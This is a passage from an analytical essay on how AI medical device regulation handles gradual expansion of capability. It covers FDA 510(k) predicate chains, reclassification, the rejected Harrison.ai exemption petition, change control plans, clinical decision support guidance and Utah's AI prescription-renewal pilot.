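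The finding that no detection device has a mismatch is solid, though it covers only six devices. All six are for the chest, and most detect lung nodules.

The result for triage devices depends on what counts as the same task. Only 31 of the 67 triage products deal with brain images, so many of the products must examine a different organ from the stroke tool. Youssef and colleagues still counted them as matching, presumably because all of them flag urgent scans. But they counted OsteoDetect and Transpara as a mismatch, even though both find and characterise abnormalities. If they had applied one rule consistently, they would have found either many changes of task in triage or fewer in diagnosis.

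Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist, thinks the triage category is too broad. In *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?* (2023), he asks how software that looks for a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray can be the same as software that looks for a brain aneurysm on a CT scan. The entry for the main triage code in the FDA's *Product Classification* gives the target area as "the human body". The regulation for that code also covers a tool that moves suspicious mammograms up a radiologist's list, according to a record at Innolitics.

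Triage limits harm in a way that Harvey's objection leaves out. If the software misses an urgent scan, a radiologist still reads it in the normal order, so the patient is no worse off than without the software unless staff have come to rely on its flags. That reliance could be much more dangerous for a stroke than for a mammogram, where a delay of a few hours hardly matters.

### Broad categories and specific tests

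The FDA's defenders can reply that it drew these categories broadly on purpose, and the record supports them. The agency wrote the broad definition before ScreenPoint filed anything, and kept the wording when it formally added the device type to the federal code in June 2025. FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) dates the classification itself from OsteoDetect's authorisation. By 2025 the agency had seen seven years of products under the definition and could have narrowed it.

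The reply also relies on the tests that come with the category. Each type has "special controls", which are requirements that every product of that type must meet. For software that both detects and diagnoses, the manufacturer must measure its accuracy on images that represent its intended patients and show that it improves the performance of the clinicians who will use it. A study of wrist X-rays cannot satisfy either requirement for software that reads mammograms.

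ScreenPoint therefore ran its own study. Fourteen radiologists read 240 mammograms, 100 of which showed cancer, and their average AUC rose from 0.866 without Transpara to 0.886 with it. This case is very different from the metal hip, where comparison with predicates replaced clinical testing. For Transpara, the comparison determined which rules applied, and those rules required a test of the new task.

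Cancer is rare in real screening but appeared in two in five of the study's images, so a hospital cannot use the results to predict how many extra tumours or false alarms to expect. On its own, Transpara scored 0.887, better than 11 of the 14 radiologists. It counts as an aid because, under its intended use, a physician also reads the images. On that basis, a program could become much more accurate than its users and stay in the same category.

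Later versions of Transpara had lighter tests. For 3D mammograms, ScreenPoint ran a second study, in which 18 radiologists improved from 0.833 to 0.863, according to Innolitics. For a later version, it tested only the software, on 9,122 exams. Innolitics reports that the new version scored 0.949 on ordinary mammograms, up from its predecessor's 0.929, and 0.931 on 3D ones, up from 0.917. As in bio-creep, the reference point moved between versions, but here the software got better. ScreenPoint did not retest how radiologists behave with the stronger version, and they may check its output less carefully as it improves.

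The defence is weaker for EchoGo Pro and Brainomix. Coronary artery disease is not a lesion suspicious of cancer on any ordinary reading, so the FDA appears to have applied the category beyond its wording. The makers may well have supplied good data for the new task, and the special controls for diagnosis software also require evidence that readers perform better with it. But a category written for suspected cancers does not specify which errors matter most in a heart patient.

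Special controls also don't settle whether a new task belongs in a stricter category. De Novo review considers the risks of a novel use directly, whereas ScreenPoint only had to persuade the FDA that breast screening raised no different questions from wrist X-rays, which is debatable. Someone with a broken wrist is in pain and will probably come back if the doctor misses the break. Most women at a screening are healthy, a false alarm can lead to a biopsy, and a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years. The FDA could have reached the same answer after a De Novo review, but it would have had to address these differences in public.

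Outsiders can check little of the evidence the FDA saw. Youssef and colleagues found no public instructions for the people who labelled training images for any of the 98 products. For 56 products, they found nothing on how the company had established the correct answers it used to test the software. Only 13 had peer-reviewed publications, two of which were prospective trials. The FDA may hold much more in its confidential files, so these gaps are evidence of poor disclosure but don't establish that companies tested badly.

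### Why companies prefer an existing category

A company with a new diagnostic task has good reason to describe it in terms general enough to fit an existing type. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined 168 AI devices from 2024, of which 159 came through 510(k) and nine through De Novo. The median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 for a De Novo request. (Their sample is incomplete. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counts 253 authorisations for that year, probably because the FDA added many late clearances to its list after they had collected their data.)

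A larger study found a smaller gap. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* covers 952 AI devices from 1995 to 2024 and gives these figures:

| Route | Devices | Median review |
|---|---:|---:|
| 510(k) | 925 | 134 days |
| De Novo | 23 | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | 4 | 349 days |

Some of the difference arises because reviewers need longer to understand a new kind of device, so a company that moved its product from De Novo to 510(k) would not necessarily save the full seven months between the 2024 medians. Still, a few months matter to a small firm, and 502 of the 740 manufacturers in AuntMinnie's count have only one authorised AI device.

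A company can use a device type that another company has already established. Imagen needed a De Novo decision for OsteoDetect, and ScreenPoint then needed only a 510(k). ScreenPoint's review was no faster, taking 147 days, while Imagen's, which began in 2018, took at most 143. The FDA presents the easier route as a benefit. In its 2025 order, which Carey quotes at length in *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*, it says that other companies can use "the less burdensome 510(k) process" instead of filing a De Novo request. Patients gain if the later products are good, because competing tools arrive sooner. The drawback is that nobody has much reason to request a fresh review of a new task if an old category might cover it. A petition that the FDA published in December 2025 would go further and exempt some later products of all four types from 510(k) (Federal Register,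 2025).

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) studied AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. They also found that the AI's task often changed along the chains of predicates, especially in radiology, which agrees with what Youssef and colleagues found for diagnostic software.

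The share was similar in 2024. Almarie and colleagues identified 141 different predicates and could not find 50 of them (35%) on the FDA's list of AI devices. This is weaker evidence of creep than it looks, because their sample includes many CT, MRI and ultrasound machines that use AI to sharpen images. A non-AI predicate for one of these machines may be an earlier model of the same scanner, and the new model still takes pictures for a doctor to read. A diagnostic program with a non-AI predicate would be a much larger change, but their totals don't separate the two cases.

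In the 2024 sample, 137 of the 141 predicates had come through 510(k), so nearly every new device was compared with one that had also been cleared by comparison with an earlier one. The median predicate was only 2.2 years old. At that pace, a family could go through four or five generations in a decade. Almarie and colleagues traced each device back only one generation, so they can't say how far any family has moved in total.

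### Marketing, recalls and patient outcomes

A product's range of use can also grow without any new filing. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), a systematic review in *JAMA Network Open*, compared how companies market AI devices with what the FDA has cleared. According to Almarie and colleagues' summary, nearly a fifth of the devices were described as having capabilities outside their cleared indications. The surgical robots whose advertised machine-learning features were missing from their FDA summaries had the same problem.

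Advertisements do not show how hospitals use a product, and some of the mismatches may be loose wording. But this kind of growth is harder to detect than the move from OsteoDetect to Transpara, because a company that only changes its brochure does not give the FDA the notice and data that ScreenPoint provided about its new task.

Recalls so far give little sign of harm from the AI itself. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few that might have affected the AI parts of a device. That is mildly reassuring, but the devices they studied were at most a few years old, and recalls are a poor way to detect this type of failure. A surgeon can find the metal particles shed by a faulty hip implant, but when software and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the hospital may record a human error or nothing at all. A program could perform somewhat worse than its makers believe for years without anyone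 linking a particular injury to it.

A better test would measure whether products whose predicates did the same task serve patients better than products whose predicates did something else. The ten mismatches in Youssef and colleagues' sample are too few to compare recall rates, as Kadakia and colleagues did for other devices. Data on patient outcomes are even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. With so few results, nobody can tell whether a breast-cancer program with a wrist-fracture program in its chain of predicates does better or worse for patients than one whose predicates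 were all for breast cancer.

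## Moving medical software to a lower or higher risk class

Reclassification moves a whole type of software to a different risk class at once, whereas each program in the OsteoDetect and QuantX families entered an existing category through its own filing.

### Detection software moves down

In the United States, a new kind of device starts in class III automatically, whatever its risk, and stays there until the FDA moves it or finds it equivalent to a device in a lower class. In 2018, software that marks possible breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on chest X-rays or tooth decay on dental X-rays was still in class III and needed premarket approval. The FDA proposed moving all four types to class II that June, and did so in January 2020 with its final order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020).

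The law allows such a move if the controls in the lower class are enough to give reasonable assurance that the devices are safe and effective. The FDA cited nearly 20 years of experience with the software. Over the previous ten years, the agency had received no medical device reports, the filings that record suspected injuries and malfunctions. The only recall concerned a product that its maker had distributed without approval. In the 2018 proposal, which RAPS quotes, the agency added that other detection software was already in class II and had a similar safety profile. So the FDA relied on comparison here too, but it compared two types of software rather than two products. Anyone who disagreed had two months to object.

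The FDA received only two comments, both broadly in favour. One commenter asked it to require makers to collect data after sale, retrain clinicians periodically and follow a set quality-assurance process. The agency refused all three. It said that nothing in those 20 years had suggested a need for studies after sale, and that it could still order them under a separate power.

Makers of this software must still file a 510(k) and meet new special controls. As with detection-with-diagnosis software, these include evidence that the product improves clinicians' performance. The label must also explain how to read images with the software and when it may fail. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* quotes the agency's reasoning that reader studies, which measure clinicians' performance with and without the software, can mitigate the risk of false positives and false negatives.

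The order also limits the software's autonomy. Software in this category may not replace a radiologist's review, sort cases by urgency or recommend a diagnosis. A product that does any of these falls outside the category, however similar it is to its predicate.

The clean record behind the order is weaker evidence than it sounds. The American College of Radiology (2026), a professional association, told the FDA in a later dispute that radiologists who disagree with the software usually write their report and move on. Few such disagreements reach the FDA's database. Reader studies also have limits. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) mention an older generation of mammography software that improved detection in clinical evaluations but later turned out to bring women little benefit, partly because clinicians used it differently in practice. But mammography software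 was in class III at the time, so the stricter category did not prevent the problem.

### Europe moves software up

In the European Union, by contrast, almost all medical software now falls in class IIa or higher, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. Rule 11 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation sets these classes, and most apps that help patients manage their own conditions are in class IIa or higher, as Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) points out. Only software in class I, the lowest, can go on sale without an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that checks products against the regulation.

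The FDA's order covers four named uses, and the agency issued it after long experience with the products. Rule 11 applies to medical software in general, including programs not yet written. A company cannot avoid it by pointing to an older product that was once in class I. The rule therefore guards well against creep at the bottom of the scale, though it also requires an outside assessment for some fairly harmless apps. It does much less about a program that grows more capable within its class.

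On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including Rule 11. According to RAPS, a Commission official said the aim was to match software's class more closely to its clinical risk and to avoid pushing it into a higher class. Commentators disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie expects lower classes for some software, and any product that dropped to class I would no longer need assessment by a notified body. Solicitors Journal describes the changes as modest and as largely confirming that almost all medical software belongs in class IIa or above. If that is right, few products would avoid this assessment. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in March 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) published a summary of it.

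### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology AI, asked the FDA to loosen its rules in another way. The software would stay in class II, but a company that already held one clearance could sell further products without a 510(k). The petition covered all four kinds of software that help clinicians interpret images. In its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the company said the affected product codes account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

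Under the proposal described in Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a company with a clearance for triage software could have skipped the 510(k) only for more triage software. A clearance for any one of detection, diagnosis or detection-with-diagnosis software would have exempted the company's later products of all three types. The company would also have had to monitor each product after sale, and to sell it only to sites that trained their users and had staff qualified to read the images unaided. The existing special controls would have stayed in force, but the FDA would no longer have checked before sale whether a product met them.

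Under the petition, a product would have qualified if its maher had once obtained clearance for another product, even if the new product did not resemble an earlier one. A company with clearance for software that marks tooth decay on X-rays could then have sold software that diagnoses breast cancer, and no reviewer would have seen the data first.

Harrison.ai argued that American patients were missing out on AI. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post published after the decision, the company says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. It also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. According to the petition, makers often limit their products to a few narrow tasks for the American market. Harrison.ai's own nine clearances, which cover 13 indications, give some idea of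 the burden of getting clearance, since the kind of tool it wants to sell looks for more than 100 findings on a single chest X-ray.

The company has an obvious commercial interest, but delay can harm patients. At a rural hospital, it may take hours for a radiologist to read an X-ray taken at night, and software could detect a collapsed lung sooner. However, the adoption figures don't show that having more AI has made patients abroad healthier. As Lunde found, almost nobody has measured that, even for FDA-authorised products.

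Most of the comments the FDA received opposed the petition. In its comment, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) argued that a regulator can learn little from a company's success with mammograms about how its software will perform on lung nodules, because the patients, the images and even the physics of the scanners differ.

The American College of Radiology worried about how companies might use the exemption, though it did not oppose the petition outright. A company could file a "strategic" 510(k) for a simple product just to qualify for the exemption on a more complex one. A company could also choose the wrong product code for a new device, because the FDA would no longer assign the code during review. Small practices would have to take the maker's word for how well a product worked, since they lack the staff and funding to test it themselves.

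If the FDA did grant an exemption, the College wanted it to cover only products similar to the one already cleared. It thought experience with chest CT could count towards software for abdominal CT, but a clearance for flat chest X-rays should not cover 3D scans. A clearance for a narrow program also should not cover one built on a general-purpose foundation model, unless the new program did a similar narrow task. These limits would have brought back some of the product-by-product comparison that the petition removed.

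### Why the FDA refused

The FDA had to decide quickly. Under the statute, a petition of this kind counts as granted if the agency does not respond within 180 days. The agency generally considers four questions, which it listed in its notice of the petition (FDA, 2025):

- Does the type of device have a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks?
- Do people already understand well what makes it safe and effective?
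- Would users readily notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or would such changes add little risk?
- Would changes to the device be unlikely to move it into another class?

On 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline, the FDA refused the petition in a 16-page letter. *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026) describes a thorough rejection of the whole idea, although the Trump administration had told the agency to remove barriers for medical AI and the new head of its digital health centre had once worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary. The FDA had given way to a company and its supporters in Congress in the Menaflex case, but it did not give way here.

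The FDA's central reason for rejecting the exemption arguments was that a clearance assesses one device and does not show that the company is competent to make the next. "Holding a 510(k) clearance may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" even in the methods behind the cleared product, the agency wrote, as quoted by Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A new task may need different clinical experts, images and ways of establishing the correct answer. The FDA added that testing software that finds abnormalities requires different methods from testing software that scores an abnormality the user has already found, so a company could be good at one and poor at the other.

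The agency also reviewed every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software. It had put each one on hold before clearing it, partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had an authorisation for similar software.

Harrison.ai reads the same figure as a sign that the FDA demands the wrong evidence, since even experienced companies never get it right the first time. The figure alone can't settle this, because a hold may mean that the FDA found a serious weakness or that it wanted one more table. Every filing was put on hold, so the comparison also can't show whether experienced companies make fewer or smaller mistakes than new ones. It does show that experience was not enough to get a filing through without questions from the FDA. Under the petition, the FDA would not have asked those questions.

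Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would notice if the software got worse. The FDA disagreed, because the true answer often isn't available when a radiologist reads the scan. If a program marks a spot on a screening mammogram, the physician may need a biopsy to find out whether the mark was right.

Finally, Harrison.ai pointed to the small number of adverse events linked to such software. The FDA replied that nobody records performance failures such as false positives as adverse events, and that its own reviews may be one reason for the low number. This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for the agency's 2020 order, which relied partly on ten years without a device report. The two decisions are still compatible, because the 2020 order replaced a strict review with a lighter one that still required test results, whereas the petition would have removed review before sale.

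Since the refusal, Harrison.ai has supported letting companies test the software alone instead of running reader studies. The American College of Radiology had suggested something similar for exempted products, provided that their users could interpret the images unaided. Such tests would be cheaper and faster, but reader studies are the only special control that measures what happens when a clinician uses the software.

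### How a predetermined change control plan works

The FDA suggested that companies could achieve some of the petition's aims with a predetermined change control plan, which is a list of future changes, with tests for them, that the agency authorises in advance. The company can then make those changes without a new filing each time.

Caption Health's software for heart ultrasound is an early example. It estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The FDA authorised it through De Novo in February 2023, and in June 2026 it added the new device type to the federal code with an order in the Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). The type covers only software that takes measurements from images, but its special controls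 show how a plan works:

1. The company documents the changes it intends to make.
2. It describes how it will develop and test each change, and what performance the changed software must reach.
3. It assesses the risks of each change and explains how it will reduce them.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. When the company makes a listed change, it runs the agreed tests.
6. It then updates the label with the change, the software's current performance and a version history, and informs users in the way it has described.

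The company must test the device's performance on images it did not use in training, including enough cases from each important patient group to measure performance in that group.

The plan covers only listed changes that reach the required performance. The definition of this device type sets a further limit, since software that began to recommend treatment would no longer be a measuring tool. A change outside these limits falls under the ordinary rules, and the company may need to make a new submission.

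Within those limits, a plan can allow a product to do more than it did at first. The risks that the FDA identified for this type include poor performance of "planned additional device capabilities", so the agency evidently expects some plans to include them.

### How companies updated AI devices before the plans

Wu and colleagues studied what companies changed when they had to file again for each significant update. They grouped 567 FDA authorisations, dating up to July 2023, into 416 AI devices. They counted a new authorisation as an update if the company named one of its own AI devices as the predicate and both had the same product code. Of the 416 devices, 101 had at least one update, a median of 17 months after the previous authorisation.

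| What changed | Updated devices |
|---|---:|
| New or additional prediction task | 55 |
| Software, hardware or interface, but not the model | 37 |
| Unspecified change to the model | 22 |
| Type of image or signal accepted | 21 |
| Design of the model | 13 |
| Retraining on new data | 6 |
| Intended patients | 5 |

A device can appear in more than one row. FractureDetect, for example, went from finding breaks in wrists to finding them in ankles, elbows and other places.

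Lefkovich and Rothenberg's method for surgical robots would miss these changes because they occur within a single product code. Companies were nine times as likely to report a new task as to report retraining, which suggests that they updated their products mainly to expand what they could sell. The FDA saw each of these updates, though. The study can't count changes that a company considered too small to file.

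Wu and colleagues also tested how retraining affects a model's performance. They built models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, each trained on patients from one of three American hospitals. A model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston had an AUC of 0.878 on that hospital's patients and 0.782 on patients at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Retraining it on 5,000 NIH images raised its AUC to 0.850 at the NIH but lowered it to 0.610 in Boston, not far above guessing. Across all pairs of hospitals, retraining raised the AUC at the new site by 0.075 on average and lowered it at the original site by 0.176.

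The researchers used a simple form of retraining on a single diagnosis, and a company could probably limit the loss by including the old images in the retraining. The result still matters for change control plans, because the Boston model would pass under a plan that allows retraining for new hospitals and requires a test only on the new patients.

### Do the plans limit creep?

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), which summarises their letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. The count may be slightly low, because they date the first plan to the third quarter of 2023 and Caption Health had one in February 2023. They regard the low uptake as a missed opportunity but could not identify what is causing it. RSNA wants the FDA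 to strengthen the plans, make them compulsory, and let radiologists as well as vendors report problems directly to the agency. Harrison.ai thinks the plans do not address the main problem, because a company still needs the same costly evidence to bring a tool with many findings to market.

A plan can limit creep because it lets the FDA see several steps at once, which a chain of 510(k)s does not. The reviewer sees the original product and the intended end point together, and the company has to meet standards it agreed to before it knew the results. In the warehouse example, a plan would work like the cap at 50% above the original robot, but only if it included that cap.

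It also allows growth that the FDA will not examine again before release. If the plan names the new task, the patients and the accuracy required, the agency has made a decision about that growth, so it is not creep. A plan that promised only "improved performance" or "additional findings" would come close to authorising creep in advance. Outsiders can't always tell from the public information which kind of plan the FDA has authorised. Dabek and colleagues found a list of changes for 90% of the plans, but a method for making and testing them for only 83%, and an assessment of their impact for 72%.

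The fixed reference point also lasts only as long as the plan. With its next filing, a company can propose another plan that starts from a more capable product. To detect gradual changes that add up across plans, the FDA would have to compare the new end point with the product it first authorised, as well as with the latest version.

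## Clinical decision software that falls outside device law

Some medical software has no risk class. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress changed the legal definition of a device to exclude certain programs that advise clinicians. Their developers need no 510(k), predicate or change control plan, and the FDA does not examine the programs before hospitals use them. The exclusion is based on the assumption that a clinician, not the software, makes the decision.

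### The four criteria

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, explains how the agency reads the law. Software is outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
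3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion keeps image-reading programs such as OsteoDetect and Transpara under device law, and the third does the same for software that advises patients or their carers.

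The fourth criterion is about what the developer intends. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, methods and test results in plain language, and says some may need to run usability tests. It does not ask them to measure how often clinicians check a recommendation before following it.

These rules should resist creep better than a 510(k) in one respect, because each version of a program has to meet the same four criteria, however closely it resembles the previous one. But the criteria restrict the software's inputs, users and purpose, not its capability. A developer could replace a simple table of guidelines with a powerful AI model and stay outside device law, as long as clinicians could still review the reasons for its advice. The developer also decides for itself whether the software meets the criteria, without filing anything.

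Congress allowed the health secretary to bring a type of software back under device law, after notice and public comment, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But the government would first have to learn of the problem, and it receives no filings that would help it do so.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance took a much narrower view of the exclusion than its 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. On 6 January 2026 the agency loosened its reading without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call skipping that step unusual for such substantive changes. The agency made a minor correction on 29 January.

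These are the main differences between the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) and the version now in force:

| Subject | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurements (criterion 1) | Repeated measurements form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device | The same, but vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not form a pattern |
| Medical information (criterion 2) | Information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Less common information also counts if accepted sources support its relevance |
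| A single recommendation (criterion 3) | Device | Still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk scores (criterion 3) | Device | The FDA deleted this statement and will not enforce the rules for several examples |
| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4, and in the FDA's examples usually criterion 3 as well |
| Explaining the method (criterion 4) | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, with as much detail as the user needs |

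Most of these changes are small. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) argues that removing urgency and automation from the discussion of criterion 3 lets more software fall outside device law. Gonzalez and Newberger think the removal changes nothing in practice. They are right, because the FDA now considers both factors under criterion 4, and software that fails any one criterion is a device.

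The new policy on single recommendations matters more. It relies on enforcement discretion, a regulator's stated intention not to enforce rules that legally apply. Under the 2022 guidance, developers seemed to have to list several options even when only one made sense. The law firm Covington says this was hard to reconcile with good clinical practice. The complaint is fair, because adding an inferior drug to the list does not help the patient.

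The FDA wanted lists because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. In 2022 it wrote that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. The 2026 guidance still discusses automation bias but omits this point, and it offers no new evidence that clinicians can handle single answers safely. The old restriction was not well supported either. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that the only source the FDA cites for its concern is an aerospace paper from 2004.

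The guidance also does not define "clinically appropriate", as Covington notes. In one of the FDA's examples, a program may give several possible diagnoses, or only one if the alternatives are highly improbable. The program has to estimate how improbable they are, which is the kind of judgement the clinician is supposed to check. If the program wrongly excludes a diagnosis, the clinician may never see it.

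Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion if the policy goes badly. If the FDA had instead declared that such software meets the third criterion and is therefore not a device, it would first have to change its reading of the statute before regulating the software.

### One program in five versions

Suppose a company sells doctors a program for preventing heart attacks and makes it more autonomous with each version. The first three versions use only ordinary medical records and explain their reasoning.

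| Version | What the program does | Criteria it fails | Status in 2022 | Status in 2026 |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists suitable cholesterol drugs | None | Not a device | Not a device |
| 2 | Names the only appropriate drug | 3 | Device | Device, rules not enforced |
| 3 | Estimates the patient's long-term risk of a heart attack | 3 | Device | Device, rules not enforced |
| 4 | Predicts a heart attack within 24 hours | 3 and 4 | Device | Device, rules enforced |
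| 5 | Orders treatment without asking a doctor | 3 and 4 | Device | Device, rules enforced |

The first four versions closely follow examples in the guidance. The fifth does not, but it clearly falls within device law because the software replaces the doctor's judgement and leaves nobody to review the recommendation.

The program legally becomes a device at version 2, when it first names a single drug, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules until version 4. If several drugs were appropriate and version 2 named only one, the FDA would enforce the rules from version 2. Before 2026, the company would have needed to deal with the FDA at version 2 in either case.

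Software could move from version 3 to version 4 in small steps. The FDA gives 90-day and one-year forecasts of death after a lung transplant as examples of software it will not regulate, and a 24-hour forecast of a cardiovascular event as one it will. It does not say how it would treat forecasts between 24 hours and 90 days. A company could shorten its forecast from a year to 90 days, then to a month and then to a week, and argue each time that doctors still had time to think. A limit in days would remove the ambiguity, as the fixed cap did for the warehouse robot.

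The FDA's limits on data are firmer. If version 3 also analysed a heart scan or used genetic variants with no established relevance to its prediction, the FDA would regulate it even if the doctor had plenty of time.

### Wearables and wellness claims

On the same day in January, the FDA revised its policy on general wellness products, such as fitness trackers. It had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable that estimates blood pressure. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the agency argued then that measuring blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease, whatever the company said the product was for.

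The new policy abandons that argument. A non-invasive sensor may estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or glucose without becoming a medical device if the maker intends the readings solely for wellness. The product must not guide treatment or replace an authorised device, and the maker must validate any values that resemble clinical ones. It may suggest that a user see a health professional, but it may not call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse users, who won't be told why they should seek advice.

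Two identical sensors can now be classified differently because their makers advertise them differently. Sheppard Mullin makes the same point about the guidance on decision software. A maker can therefore greatly improve a sensor without leaving the wellness category.

### General-purpose language models

A general-purpose chatbot may give medical advice even if it was never sold for that purpose. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) found that they could readily induce two popular large language models to give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a device, across a range of scenarios. They concluded that such models may need regulation if hospitals formally adopt them for clinical use.

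The experiment shows that a model's declared purpose does not reliably indicate what it can do. It does not show how often doctors ask for such advice or whether the advice harms patients, and the models tested are now old.

In August 2026 the FDA published the discussion paper on generative AI that would base requirements on a product's autonomy and the consequences of its errors. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would rank low and advice on adjusting insulin would rank high, although both are only information. Among products that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

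Several details would make creep harder. The FDA would judge the substance of the output, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a product count as less directive. It would assess whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and drift into directions for a patient. It would also test whether users can push a product outside its intended scope, the weakness that Weissman and colleagues exposed.

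These are still only ideas, and the paper does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to adopt them. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. According to Taylor, the agency plans to draft guidance over the coming year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks the agency not to apply them to software outside the legal definition of a device. If the FDA agrees, the best protection against creep will not cover the software that Congress excluded.

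The FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model, through the ordinary 510(k) route in December 2025, according to Innolitics, which describes it as a conversational program that contains a fixed protocol and is supervised by a clinician. MedTech Dive nevertheless reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, possibly because it does not count products whose treatment rules are fixed. UpDoc can now serve as a predicate, so the next company may only have to show that its less constrained program raises no different safety questions.

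### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

On 6 January 2026, the day the FDA released its guidance, Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the country's first state-approved programme to let AI "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals.

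The system can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. It cannot start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It began with 192 drugs, and physicians were to review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

A sample of 250 is small for this purpose. Even if the physicians found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% (3 ÷ 250) at the usual 95% confidence level, or 12 serious errors for every 1,000 patients.

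The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in about the first three months, when a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Doctronic's analysis of cases where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed put the risk at minor to moderate at most. An outside team that attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because people reviewed every request, these results can't show how safe the system would be without that review.

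Utah relaxed its own rules to approve the pilot, but this does not change the federal definition of a device. According to Covington, the FDA's January guidance does not address AI prescription renewals. As long as a clinician authorises every renewal, Doctronic could argue that its AI only makes recommendations, although patients also use the system. Once the AI renews prescriptions alone, it would fail the third and fourth criteria and, on the FDA's reading, be a device.

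Other states may not accept prescriptions renewed by Utah's AI. Licensing laws assume the prescriber is human, and Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* asks whether a pharmacy elsewhere can treat an AI renewal as valid. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title.

### Comparing the AI with ordinary renewals

Critics wanted Doctronic to consult each patient's full medical record, because the AI may otherwise see only which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. In a *Policy Memorandum* dated 6 May 2026, the Utah office argued that a strict rule on records would hold the AI to a standard that several existing ways of renewing prescriptions do not meet. Pharmacists in most states can already give a limited refill from dispensing records when they cannot reach the prescriber. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have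 never met, and in ordinary clinics a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little individual review.

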